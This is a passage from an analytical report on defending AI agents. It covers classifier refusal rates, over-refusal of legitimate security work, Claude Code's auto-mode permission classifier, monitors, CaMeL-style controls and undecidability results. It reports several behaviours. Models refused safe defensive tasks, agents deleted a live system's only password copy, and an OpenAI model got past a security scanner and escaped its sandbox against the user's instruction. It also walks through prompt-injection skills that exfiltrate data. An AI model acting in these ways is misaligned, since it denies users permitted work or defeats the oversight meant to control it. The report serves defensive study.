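Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing at about 1% and describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 2025 rate of 0.38%. Compared with the first row of the table, the drop is about a third, and the two intermediate designs refused even less. The evidence that the final design is more robust is also thin, since its figure is based on one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts.

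Anthropic also reports that a bug bounty, a programme that pays people to find flaws, turned up one universal jailbreak against the first generation. It reports none so far against the new system. Anthropic built and tested both generations itself, though it paid outsiders to attack them. The results are still impressive. A text classifier can screen an enormous amount of conversation for a few forbidden subjects with little computation and very few refusals.

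### From forbidden subjects to instructions that serve someone else

A detector can check whether a passage explains how to purify a restricted chemical by looking only at the passage. A detector for malicious skills has to apply a different sort of rule, perhaps "flag instructions that serve someone other than the user", which depends on the user and whoever receives the result as well as the instruction.

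This difference makes it hard to generate training data. Whether Schmotz and colleagues' line about "our central server" is harmful depends on the company's policy. A developer following Anthropic's method would therefore have to include the same sentence in both the harmful and the harmless examples, and a detector trained on the sentence alone could not learn to tell them apart. The developer could add the company's policy to each example, but then the detector would no longer be judging only what the skill says.

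False alarms would probably be more common too. Few conversations with Claude come near chemical weapons, but every skill consists of instructions from someone other than the user, and many legitimate skills send data elsewhere. A skill detector would therefore mostly check harmless text that resembles harmful text, like the chemistry questions on which Anthropic's first generation of detectors made more mistakes.

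Sharma and colleagues tested a chatbot on preset questions and acknowledge that other uses remain an open question. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* is more pessimistic about filters that classify an agent's input as malicious or normal. It reports that these filters usually miss fully developed attacks, and compares the task to "detecting a lie or misinformation", often without the necessary context.

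Some of the success in narrow domains should still transfer. An instruction to conceal an upload from the user is suspicious whoever owns the server, and so is a request for a password that the task doesn't need. A classifier can learn to recognise these the same way it learns to recognise forbidden chemistry.

### Inferring intent from dual-use requests

Purpose is harder for models to judge in computer security, because many requests are dual-use, meaning they could help either a defender or an attacker. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of real users' requests, notes that the same model may be asked to polish a scammer's email and to draft a reply that wastes the scammer's time. It recommends measuring refusal of malicious requests and over-refusal of legitimate ones together,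 because improving only one makes the other worse.

Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, did this for ten recent models, using 430 tasks with known software flaws. For each task, they asked a model to find and explain a flaw, then to demonstrate it, and finally to turn it into a working attack. Three security experts rated how much work would remain between each demonstration and a real attack. The researchers counted all explanations and the 157 less advanced demonstrations as safe, and everything else as risky. They scored the models by

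$$\text{refusal quality} = \text{share of safe requests accepted} + \text{share of risky requests refused} - 1.$$

A model that refuses everything scores 0, as does one that accepts everything, and a perfect model scores 1.

Five of the seven closed models, which people can use only through a provider's service, refused every risky request. They also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones, including all 157 safe demonstrations. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 0.724, slightly less than the 0.733 that a fixed rule would have scored by accepting every request for an explanation and refusing all others. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, refused almost nothing and completed about 60% of the risky requests that the researchers could check.

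Of the two closed models that accepted some risky requests, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93% of the safer demonstrations but 76% of the riskier ones. GPT-5.6 Terra did better, refusing 4% of the safer demonstrations and 13% of the riskier ones, but the gap was small.

These scores show that content filters in commercial use currently achieve strictness by refusing a lot of legitimate work. They don't prove that the models cannot tell the requests apart, because providers' filters and automatic switches to another model accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' refusals, and a provider may have chosen to block everything beyond an explanation. The experts also disagreed among themselves, placing a demonstration on the same side of the line in only 82% of paired ratings.

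This has already affected defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. Saebo and colleagues report that leading models refused to help Hugging Face with critical defensive work, and that the company used open-weight models instead.

Telling the model the purpose doesn't solve the problem. Saebo and colleagues put explanations such as "I'm on the security engineering team" in front of 50 tasks. Three of the five models hardly changed. Claude Opus 5.5's acceptance rate for safe requests fell from 53% to between 37% and 51%, depending on the explanation. GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky requests. In the older test by Campbell and colleagues, the models refused 21.8% of requests that claimed authorisation, but only 13.7% of the same requests without the claim.

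*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) found that three leading models refused a request that opened with a malicious purpose but carried out the same actions when the opening was different. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), which keeps a task fixed while varying the user's intent, found that models could look safe on average and still change their behaviour after a minor rewording.

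Linder and colleagues conclude that, in general, nobody can reliably deduce a user's true intent from the request. They propose judging the request's technical substance instead: how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much damage could follow, how difficult the work is, how much the answer would help a defender, and how often legitimate users ask for it. Under this approach, the verdict is the same whatever purpose the user states. The honest and dishonest backup skills also get the same verdict as each other, because their technical substance is identical.

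OpenAI has moved away from inferring intent in two ways. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training models to judge whether their answer is safe, instead of whether the request is malicious, so that they can give partial help with a doubtful request. OpenAI has also begun to grant access to its strongest security capabilities based on how much it trusts the user. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber*, trusted users still meet refusals in some authorised work, such as testing a client's defences by attacking them.

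Judging the answer works well when the answer is an explanation, because most of what makes an explanation dangerous is in its text. But an agent's answer may be a tool call that uploads an archive, and the text of the call does not show whether the user agreed to the upload.

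## The case for checking actions against what the user authorised

The user's messages may show whether they agreed to the backup skill's upload. If the user wrote "back up this project to our company server", the agent is doing what they asked. If the user only asked for a change to a setting, the agent had no permission to send the files anywhere. This suggests a third approach, which treats an action as harmful when it exceeds what the user authorised. Such a detector needs a record of the agent's actions and the user's messages, and it can discard most other text.

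### Permission as the standard of harm

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that issues a refund. The agent is allowed to do this while its delegation is active but not after it has been revoked. The refund is identical in both cases, so neither its description nor its effects can show whether it was legitimate.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, apply a similar standard to programming. They call an operation $op$ overeager if

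$$op \notin A \;\wedge\; \left(\Delta\Sigma^{\text{write}}_{op} \neq \emptyset \;\vee\; \Delta\Sigma^{\text{read}}_{op} \cap R_{\text{sensitive}} \neq \emptyset\right).$$

Here $A$ is the set of actions that the user's prompt authorises, explicitly or implicitly. The two $\Delta\Sigma$ terms stand for what the operation changes and what it reads, and $R_{\text{sensitive}}$ is a list of sensitive places, such as folders of access keys. An action is overeager if it falls outside $A$ and either changes something or reads something sensitive. Qu and colleagues use this definition for cases where an agent takes a harmless request too far. It applies equally to the thief's backup skill, because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

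In one of their scenarios, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, and one is an old-looking backup with the only copy of a live system's passwords. Three of the four agents tested, including Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, deleted the passwords. A text scanner would have found nothing hostile in the request, and a behavioural monitor would have recorded file deletions, which are expected in a tidying job.

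Jing and colleagues tested whether automated reviewers can apply this standard. They wrote 50 scenarios, each placing the same operation in four contexts, two lawful and two forbidden, and used 40 of them for the main test. Qwen3Guard, a classifier for unsafe content, approved all 80 lawful requests but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. Two reviewers that could apply an authorisation policy, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard, judged all 160 requests correctly. Five others made mistakes, so access to a policy did not by itself ensure correct judgements.

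Qwen3.5-27B was right on 99.1% of 1,215 harder requests, taken from public examples for two access-control systems. Safeguard wrongly refused 174 of 767 permitted requests, often because it missed that the user had permission indirectly. For example, it denied an employee access to an expense claim she had submitted herself.

A failed review can also look like a correct refusal. When Jing and colleagues asked a smaller model to give a structured explanation with its verdict, it gave no usable decision on 117 to 124 of the 160 inputs. Each failure stopped the operation, so anyone counting only prevented harms would have rated the model highly.

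In these tests, the reviewer was given the relevant permission, but real users seldom write one down. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code on matched scenarios with and without a paragraph stating what the user had consented to. The rate of overeager actions was 0% with the paragraph and 17.1% without it. The hard part seems to be inferring a boundary that the user has not stated.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

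An agent can ask the user instead of guessing. In tests by Qu and colleagues, OpenHands, which asks before it continues, was overeager in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the three other agents. But people tire of answering questions. Claude Code originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts and tended to stop reading them closely.

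In auto mode, a classifier handles most of these approvals. Anthropic made it the default on several plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes auto mode as the starting mode on every plan in later versions.

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager, it may honestly misjudge what an action will affect, a prompt injection may have redirected it, or the model may be pursuing a goal of its own. The remedy in all four cases is to block the action, so the classifier doesn't have to work out which reason applies. This is much of the appeal of using permission as the standard.

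Auto mode has two separate checks. One is a content-based detector for prompt injection, which scans files, web pages and other tool outputs before they reach the agent. If something looks like an attempt to take control of the agent, the detector adds a warning to be suspicious and keep to the user's request, but does not block anything.

The other check applies to what the agent does. Auto mode sorts tool calls into three groups:

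- Actions that only read or search go ahead, as do specific actions that the user has allowed in advance.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them later with version control, software that keeps a history of changes.
- The classifier judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. It first answers yes or no without reasoning, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it examines the same material again and reasons before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so this takes less compute than reasoning about every action.

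Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's own prose because the agent might talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming the user had already approved. Whether reasoning text helps monitors more than it misleads them is a separate dispute. Anthropic also withholds tool outputs, because hostile instructions usually arrive in them. If a file tells the agent to send passwords to a website and the agent tries to do so, the classifier can still detect that the user never asked for this, even though it has not read the file.

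Anthropic compared this design with two alternatives. Adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. With only the tool calls, the classifier had the fewest misses but blocked things that users had plainly requested. The comparison directly supports the third approach, because the classifier needed the user's words and much of the remaining text made it worse overall. However, Anthropic used its own test set and gives no figures for the comparison.

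The classifier treats anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" does not permit the agent to delete branches (parallel versions of the code) in bulk, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an instruction. By default the classifier trusts only the project's own code repository, but a company can add its servers to the trusted list. More than twenty other rules cover actions such as sending out internal data or disabling logs.

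These rules separate the two backup skills better than their text does. If the company has listed its server as trusted, the legitimate upload can proceed. The thief's server is not on the list, and the user never mentioned it, so the classifier should block the upload however convincingly the skill describes it. As with any record of tool calls, though, a call may not show everything the program it starts will do.

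When the classifier blocks an action, it returns the reason and the agent looks for another way to do the task. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

### Anthropic's results

Anthropic tested the system on three sets of actions. The system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, or about 40. It missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, or about nine, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data. The first stage alone would have missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions and 1.8% of the attempts to steal data, but it would have blocked 8.5% of the employees' calls.

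With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these cases when an employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as consent to a force-push, a command that can overwrite shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to correct such errors, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

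Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later comparison of the classifier with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study, and partway through each session the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode stopped 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers stopped 6 that auto mode allowed. The testers also became less careful, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

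This is good evidence that people approve prompts without reading them, but weaker evidence that a classifier understands permission better than a careful person does. The testers worked in an artificial environment where their own projects were not at risk. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so the study did not include the doubtful cases that cause most of auto mode's misses. Anthropic ran the study to support its change of default and reports no false positive rate for either the people or the classifier. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

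Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Two outside companies tested auto mode at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never received, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed.

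The other company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. However, the latest Claude models failed only 0.09% of the time on average without auto mode, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, wanted more independent confirmation. Crosley (2026) reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that another researcher's attacks succeeded against auto mode in three or four of every five runs later that August, although the samples were very small.

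### An independent test with ambiguous requests

The least favourable figures come from Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, a different paper from the one on SkillDetonate. They gave Claude Code, running in auto mode, 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks that involved deleting branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. For example, a user might write "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" when another person has a job with the same ticket number. A fixed rule determined which items the user had authorised the agent to touch.

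The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. By the researchers' count, 142 of them affected items the user had not authorised, and auto mode allowed 115 of these, a miss rate of 81.0%. Auto mode also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions.

| Test | Unauthorised or dangerous actions | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions (Anthropic) | 52 | 17% |
| Synthetic data theft (Anthropic) | 1,000 | 5.7% |
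| Planted commands (Anthropic) | 1,053 | 11% |
| Ambiguous tasks, all changes (independent) | 142 | 81.0% |
| Ambiguous tasks, changes the classifier judged (independent) | 91 | 70.3% |

Part of the gap arises because auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without running the classifier, and 93 of the 253 changes were edits of this kind. Ji and colleagues had used that folder for the files that listed jobs and stored items, and an agent that couldn't find the usual command for removing an item often edited the list instead. The researchers counted 51 unauthorised edits of this kind as misses, which is right from the user's point of view because the wrong item disappears either way. But the number depends on how the test environment was set up, and in an ordinary software project most file edits are just programming.

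The choice of tasks probably explains much of the 70.3% miss rate among actions that the classifier did judge, where coverage cannot be the cause. Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work, where an overeager action may stand out. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side, and they warn that their figures are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%.

The two teams also defined a miss differently. Anthropic started from actions that a person had objected to, while Ji and colleagues counted any action that touched an item outside the authorised list. Ji's team used a language model to label the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. They tested only Claude Sonnet 4.6, in April 2026, before Anthropic's later changes.

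The test also exposed a drawback of withholding tool outputs from the classifier. To know that a job belongs to someone else, the classifier would need the list of jobs and owners, which the agent receives as a tool output. Anthropic acknowledges that if the user never named a job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Withholding tool outputs protects the classifier from hostile text but also deprives it of facts about what the user's words refer to. One possible solution is to supply selected facts from a source that an attacker cannot write to, much as Anthropic did when it told the classifier which repositories were public.

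### From single actions to whole trajectories

Permission can also fail to protect a user when the agent divides its work into small steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems with an internal model that could work on a task for very long periods. In one case, the model was meant to solve a problem but found that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions, and it tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, but the model then found a way past it. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the outcome.

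In another case, the user had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The benchmark's public instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. Comparing that one action with the user's instruction should have been enough to flag it. The search for other people's solutions is harder to catch this way, because a monitor has to work out where the steps are leading.

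OpenAI suspended access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory as it develops. The monitor checks for signs that the model is getting around a safety boundary or a restriction set by the user. It can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and decides whether to continue. The monitor's task is broader than that of Anthropic's classifier, which also receives earlier tool calls but judges the next action rather than where the whole sequence is leading.

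OpenAI tested the monitor and the other new safeguards by rerunning the model in recreations of a small set of internal situations where it had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that those they missed were all of low severity. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

The replay is encouraging but is limited evidence of how well the monitor would work elsewhere. OpenAI doesn't report the number of cases, the recall or the false positive rate. It had used observed failures to develop its new evaluations, so the safeguards may work best on familiar incidents. The model also may not have repeated its earlier behaviour, since its outputs vary and OpenAI could not reconstruct each situation perfectly. An uneventful second run might therefore mean that the model behaved differently.

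OpenAI's judgement of severity is also open to question. One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model could stop on that machine. It did no damage because it timed out.

### Limits that need no judgement of intent

Both companies' monitors depend on a model's interpretation of what the user wanted. Fixed limits avoid this, and Anthropic has added some to auto mode, including a category of data transfers that the classifier should never approve. Even a user who wants such a transfer has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

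The simplest limit is a list of tools that the agent may use, but this is often too coarse. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a landlord's notice and raises the user's monthly rent payment. The notice also contains a hidden instruction to redirect another regular payment to a thief. Both changes use the same tool, so a list that allows the rent change also allows the theft.

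They measure how much unnecessary power a defence leaves open by offering it calls that the task doesn't need. If $C^-$ is the set of these calls and $w(c)$ a weight for the harm that call $c$ could do, the leakage is

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\sum_{c \in C^-} w(c)\,\mathbf{1}[c \text{ allowed}]}{\sum_{c \in C^-} w(c)}.$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the defence allows the call and 0 otherwise. A harmless extra read has a weight of 1, and an irreversible payment has a weight of 27. Two of the five defences tested had almost the same leakage, but one had a completion rate on ordinary tasks 37 percentage points higher than the other. The defence that completed more tasks was also slightly stricter, so a stricter limit does not have to make a defence less useful.

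A finer limit approves one exact request at a time. In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) describe a system in which the agent can propose an email or payment but cannot carry it out. A policy engine checks the complete proposal, and a separate program executes it only if every detail still matches. The match relies on a code

$$h = \text{HMAC}(k, \text{Canon}(\rho)),$$

where $\rho$ is the full request, including the recipient, $\text{Canon}$ writes it in a fixed form, and $\text{HMAC}$ is a standard function that combines it with a secret key $k$. If the agent changes the recipient after approval, the code no longer matches and the program refuses. On AgentDojo, a common benchmark for prompt injection, this cut successful attacks from 31.5% to 0.64%, while completed ordinary tasks fell from 70.1% to 60.8%. Ma and Schmid don't claim that every action the policy allows is what the user wanted.

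CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, limits where untrusted data can go. One language model reads only the user's request and other trusted information, and writes the whole plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values such as email addresses from untrusted material. An interpreter runs the plan and labels each value with its source and permitted readers. Before each tool call, it checks these labels against fixed rules. If the plan is to find Bob's address in some messages and email him, a hidden instruction in the messages might change the address, but it cannot add a step to the plan. A rule that recipients must come from a trusted source would stop the email to the false address.

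The drawback is that the planner must write the code that handles a tool's output before it has seen any. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues therefore had to describe the format of every tool's output to the planner beforehand. They tested five models on a benchmark in which several agents share the work. Giving each agent its own CaMeL still reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

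They also found that CaMeL's guarantee does not carry over from one agent to the next. When one agent delegates work to another, data that the first treated as untrusted can become part of the second's trusted instructions. Anthropic identified a related problem with auto mode, so its classifier also checks work when one agent hands it to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy is to send instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and never with separate channels. These figures are averages across models, which differed widely. Attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. For a model like that, this benchmark shows the drawbacks of the protection but little of its benefit, although stronger attacks might show more.

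CaMeL's rules also apply to one tool call at a time, so they have some of the same trouble with long sequences that OpenAI had. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check of the whole plan before it starts. A security team could require, for example, that

$$\text{Always}(\text{open}(\text{ticket}) \Rightarrow \text{Eventually}(\text{closed}(\text{ticket}))),$$

which means that the agent must at some point close every incident ticket that is open. If a possible path through the plan breaks the rule, the software shows the planner that path and asks for a repair. This is possible only because the plan exists before the agent acts. OpenAI's monitor has to infer the direction of a trajectory while the model is still making it up.

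Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to restrict. A call to an email tool sends an email, but a click might log in, delete a file or open an advertisement, depending on what is under the pointer. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to such agents and kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. The fixed plan stopped attackers from adding actions, but misleading material on the screen could still make the agent take the wrong branch.

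Foerster and colleagues add that designs of this kind have fundamental difficulty when the required steps are written in untrusted data. An agent skill from a marketplace is one such case. The planner has to read the skill to follow the instructions the user installed it for, but then the skill's author helps write the plan, and one of the steps may be a backup to the thief's server.

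## What theory says a detector cannot do

A company could avoid this problem if it had a procedure that read any skill in advance and always reported correctly whether the skill could send files to a thief. Mathematical results from the 1950s onwards rule out such a procedure for programs in general. Later results show limits on what a monitor can enforce while a program runs, and recent work extends the argument to filters for language models. Each result depends on exact assumptions and is easy to overinterpret.

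### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that no general procedure can correctly answer, for every program, a yes-or-no question about what the program computes, unless the answer is the same for all programs. One such question is whether a script ever outputs the password file. Whether the script contains the word "password" is a question about the code itself, so the theorem does not apply and a simple search can answer it.

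The usual proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish. The rest of the proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a checker could always tell whether a script ever outputs the password file.
2. Take any program A, with an input for which nobody knows whether A finishes.
3. Write a script that runs A on that input, discards whatever A produces, and then outputs the password file.
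4. The script outputs the file only if A finishes, so the checker's verdict on the script also settles whether A finishes.
5. Turing proved that no procedure can settle this for every A, so the checker cannot exist.

Rice showed that the theorem holds even for programs that return a value for every input, because there are infinitely many inputs to consider. But he noted that there will be "special methods for particular functions". For example, a short script that only copies one file to a fixed address is easy to judge.

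Rice's theorem applies directly to the scripts in a skill. The skill's written instructions are not a program in the theorem's sense, since a model may follow the same sentence differently on two occasions. But an agent that can run code can carry out any algorithm described in prose, so replacing code with prose doesn't make the general problem easier.

### Cohen's contradictory program

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, applied similar reasoning to malware. He defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Suppose that a detector $D$ correctly classifies every program as a virus or not a virus. Cohen imagined a program, $CV$, that runs $D$ on itself and then does the opposite of what $D$ predicts:

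$$CV \text{ infects other programs} \iff D(CV) = \text{not a virus}.$$

If $D$ classifies $CV$ as a virus, $CV$ infects nothing, so the verdict is wrong. If $D$ classifies $CV$ as harmless, $CV$ infects other programs, so the verdict is wrong again. Therefore, no detector can be right about every program.

The argument assumes that $D$ always returns a verdict and that $CV$ can contain a working copy of $D$. An attacker without a copy of the detector cannot write this particular program, but the proof only requires that such a program exist.

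Cohen claimed that detection by behaviour is undecidable too: no procedure can always get it right. A virus uses the same system services as legitimate software, so the defender has to define which uses are legitimate. His example is a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software. A compiler that produces a new version of itself is a virus by Cohen's definition, but it does this only when given certain source code. To predict whether it will do so, a detector has to judge the source code by its appearance, and Cohen had already shown that no detector can always do this correctly.

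This is a good argument against predicting what a program will do with each possible input. It is less convincing against a monitor that reacts after the compiler modifies a program. Such a monitor can detect the modification, but the modification alone doesn't show whether the user wanted it.

Cohen's definition does not require a virus to be harmful. He described one that compresses programs to save disk space and asks for the user's permission each time. Without that permission, the same modification would be an intrusion.

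### Watching one run

A monitor on a running agent has an easier task than the checker in Rice's theorem. It only has to determine whether a script is sending the password file now, not whether it ever will.

Cohen's program causes no contradiction here. If it consults the monitor before doing anything, the monitor can correctly report that no infection has happened so far. When the program then tries to modify another program, the monitor can stop it. The earlier report was correct because it covered only what had already happened.

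The disadvantage is that the monitor can judge only the run it has watched. A script can behave differently on the next input, so in general no finite number of harmless test runs can prove that a skill is safe.

In 2000, Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved a limit on what monitors can enforce. He considered mechanisms that observe a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. They have no information about the program's future steps or about other runs it might have made. Let $\Gamma$ be the set of runs that a rule permits, and $\sigma[..i]$ the first $i$ steps of a run $\sigma$. A monitor can enforce the rule exactly only if

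$$\sigma \notin \Gamma \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \tau:\; \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin \Gamma.$$

Every run that the rule forbids must reach a step after which no continuation $\tau$ can make it acceptable. Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property.

Schneider's example is a rule against sending anything after reading a file. A monitor for this rule only has to track whether the program has read a file. When the backup skill's script opens the project's settings file, the monitor changes from "no file read" to "file read". The upload that follows breaks the rule, and the monitor stops the script. It does this without predicting anything or interpreting the skill's text. However, it stops the honest backup as well as the thief's, because the rule applies wherever the data is going.

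For some reasonable rules, a monitor never reaches a step where the rule is certainly broken. One example, from Nikolaou and colleagues, is that an agent must eventually close every open incident ticket. However long a ticket has been open, the agent might still close it. Their software avoids the problem by checking the whole plan before it starts, and Schneider's limit doesn't cover methods that analyse a program in advance. Adding a deadline to the rule also helps. Schneider explains that "nobody may be denied a resource forever" is not a safety property, but "nobody may be denied it for longer than a set time" is.

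A monitor may be unable to prevent a violation even when the violation occurs at a definite point. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. For instance, a monitor can record that a deadline has passed but cannot prevent it from passing.

### Why one run cannot show a secret's influence

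Users often want a guarantee that private data will not influence anything an outsider can see. This is a rule about information flow, and no monitor of Schneider's kind can enforce it exactly.

Suppose the backup skill sends a 0 or a 1 to its publisher's server after each backup, and the log of one run contains a 1. The 1 might mean that the backup succeeded, or it might reveal something about a password in the project. The log would look the same either way. To find out, a tester would have to run the skill again on the same project with a different password and see whether the number changed.

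Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give a general account of such rules. An ordinary rule sorts individual runs into permitted and forbidden ones. A hyperproperty instead applies to the complete set of runs that a system could produce. One version of the information-flow rule, observational determinism, is

$$\forall t, t' \in T:\; t[0] =_L t'[0] \;\Rightarrow\; t \approx_L t'.$$

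Here $T$ is the set of all the system's possible runs, $t[0]$ is the starting state of run $t$, and the two symbols marked $L$ mean "looks the same to an outsider". If two runs start by looking the same to an outsider, they must continue to look the same, even if their secrets differ.

Clarkson and Schneider also give an example that shows why examining runs one at a time fails. A program outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing among the three at random. It satisfies the rule that its possible outputs must not depend on the secret, because both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is. If the random choice is removed so that the program always outputs the secret, it breaks the rule. But every run of the new program was also a possible run of the old one, so the fault cannot lie in any single run.

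If a script has no random behaviour, a tester can run it twice in a sandbox, changing only the password, and any difference in output proves that the password affects it. But even if the outputs match across many pairs of runs, another password might still make a difference. An agent's runs also vary by chance, so a tester would need many pairs to separate the password's effect from ordinary variation.

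Schneider notes that, in practice, systems that claim to prevent information flow enforce a stricter rule than necessary. His rule against sending after reading is one example. A program that may not send anything after opening a file cannot leak the file's contents over the network. At the extreme, a rule could prevent leaks by forbidding every run.

SkillDetonate's tracking of secrets falls partly into this category. It marks everything a program writes after reading a sensitive file, so it should flag the 0 or 1 even if the number only reports success. It is less strict when it follows secrets through the agent's model, because it looks for a marker in the model's output and would miss a choice that the secret had only influenced.

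Tracing information flow exactly takes a great deal of computation, so practical systems treat doubtful data as forbidden. Cohen argued that these restrictions accumulate over time and push a system towards complete isolation, which is secure but usually unacceptable.

### Judging language by its meaning

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) asks whether a filter can decide from a model's output alone whether its meaning is permissible. If the output may contain programs, Rice's theorem rules out a filter that is always right about what they do. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, because outputs have a maximum length and computers have limited memory, but they add that judging what software does remains hard in practice, especially when its author is trying to avoid detection.

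They therefore prove another result for outputs of limited length. It rests on three assumptions:

- The model can follow instructions to apply any reversible transformation to its output.
- The user may know how to reverse the transformation, while the filter does not know which one the user has in mind.
- A forbidden text remains forbidden after the transformation if its recipient can recover the original.

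Under these assumptions, the filter must permit every output or none. Suppose it permits some texts and forbids others. Any permitted text might be a forbidden one in disguise, because some reversible transformation would turn a forbidden text into it. The filter would therefore have to forbid the permitted text too.

The proof is valid, but it uses an extremely strict standard, under which even "good morning" is forbidden because someone might have agreed on a dangerous meaning for it. A filter that estimates what a text probably means to its likely reader has a different task. Glukhov and colleagues also note that models may not be able to apply every transformation reliably, and that attackers usually don't know exactly which outputs a filter permits.

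The result also does not apply to filters that see the user's request as well as the output, or to filters that read the model's internal state. Anthropic's newer classifiers include one that judges the whole exchange, and the probe reads Claude's activations. Glukhov and colleagues expect filters that see both the request and the output to remain vulnerable in another way, because a person may be able to assemble something harmful from answers that are each harmless. The person would need to know how the parts fit together, but Glukhov and colleagues warn that a tool acting on a model's outputs might combine them itself.

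They conclude that developers should treat filtering as a security problem and rely more on access controls, which limit what untrusted text can affect. This is similar to the argument for checking permissions, although they reached it by reasoning from the weaknesses of judging text.

### When the filter is weaker than the model

To save money, companies want filters that use much less computing power than the models they protect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this difference in computing power can make a filter fail. In the paper's main result, the filter sees each prompt before an untrusted model does. The filter's designer may have tested the model with many prompts but cannot use its internal workings. The filter must also let most innocent prompts through, since otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything.

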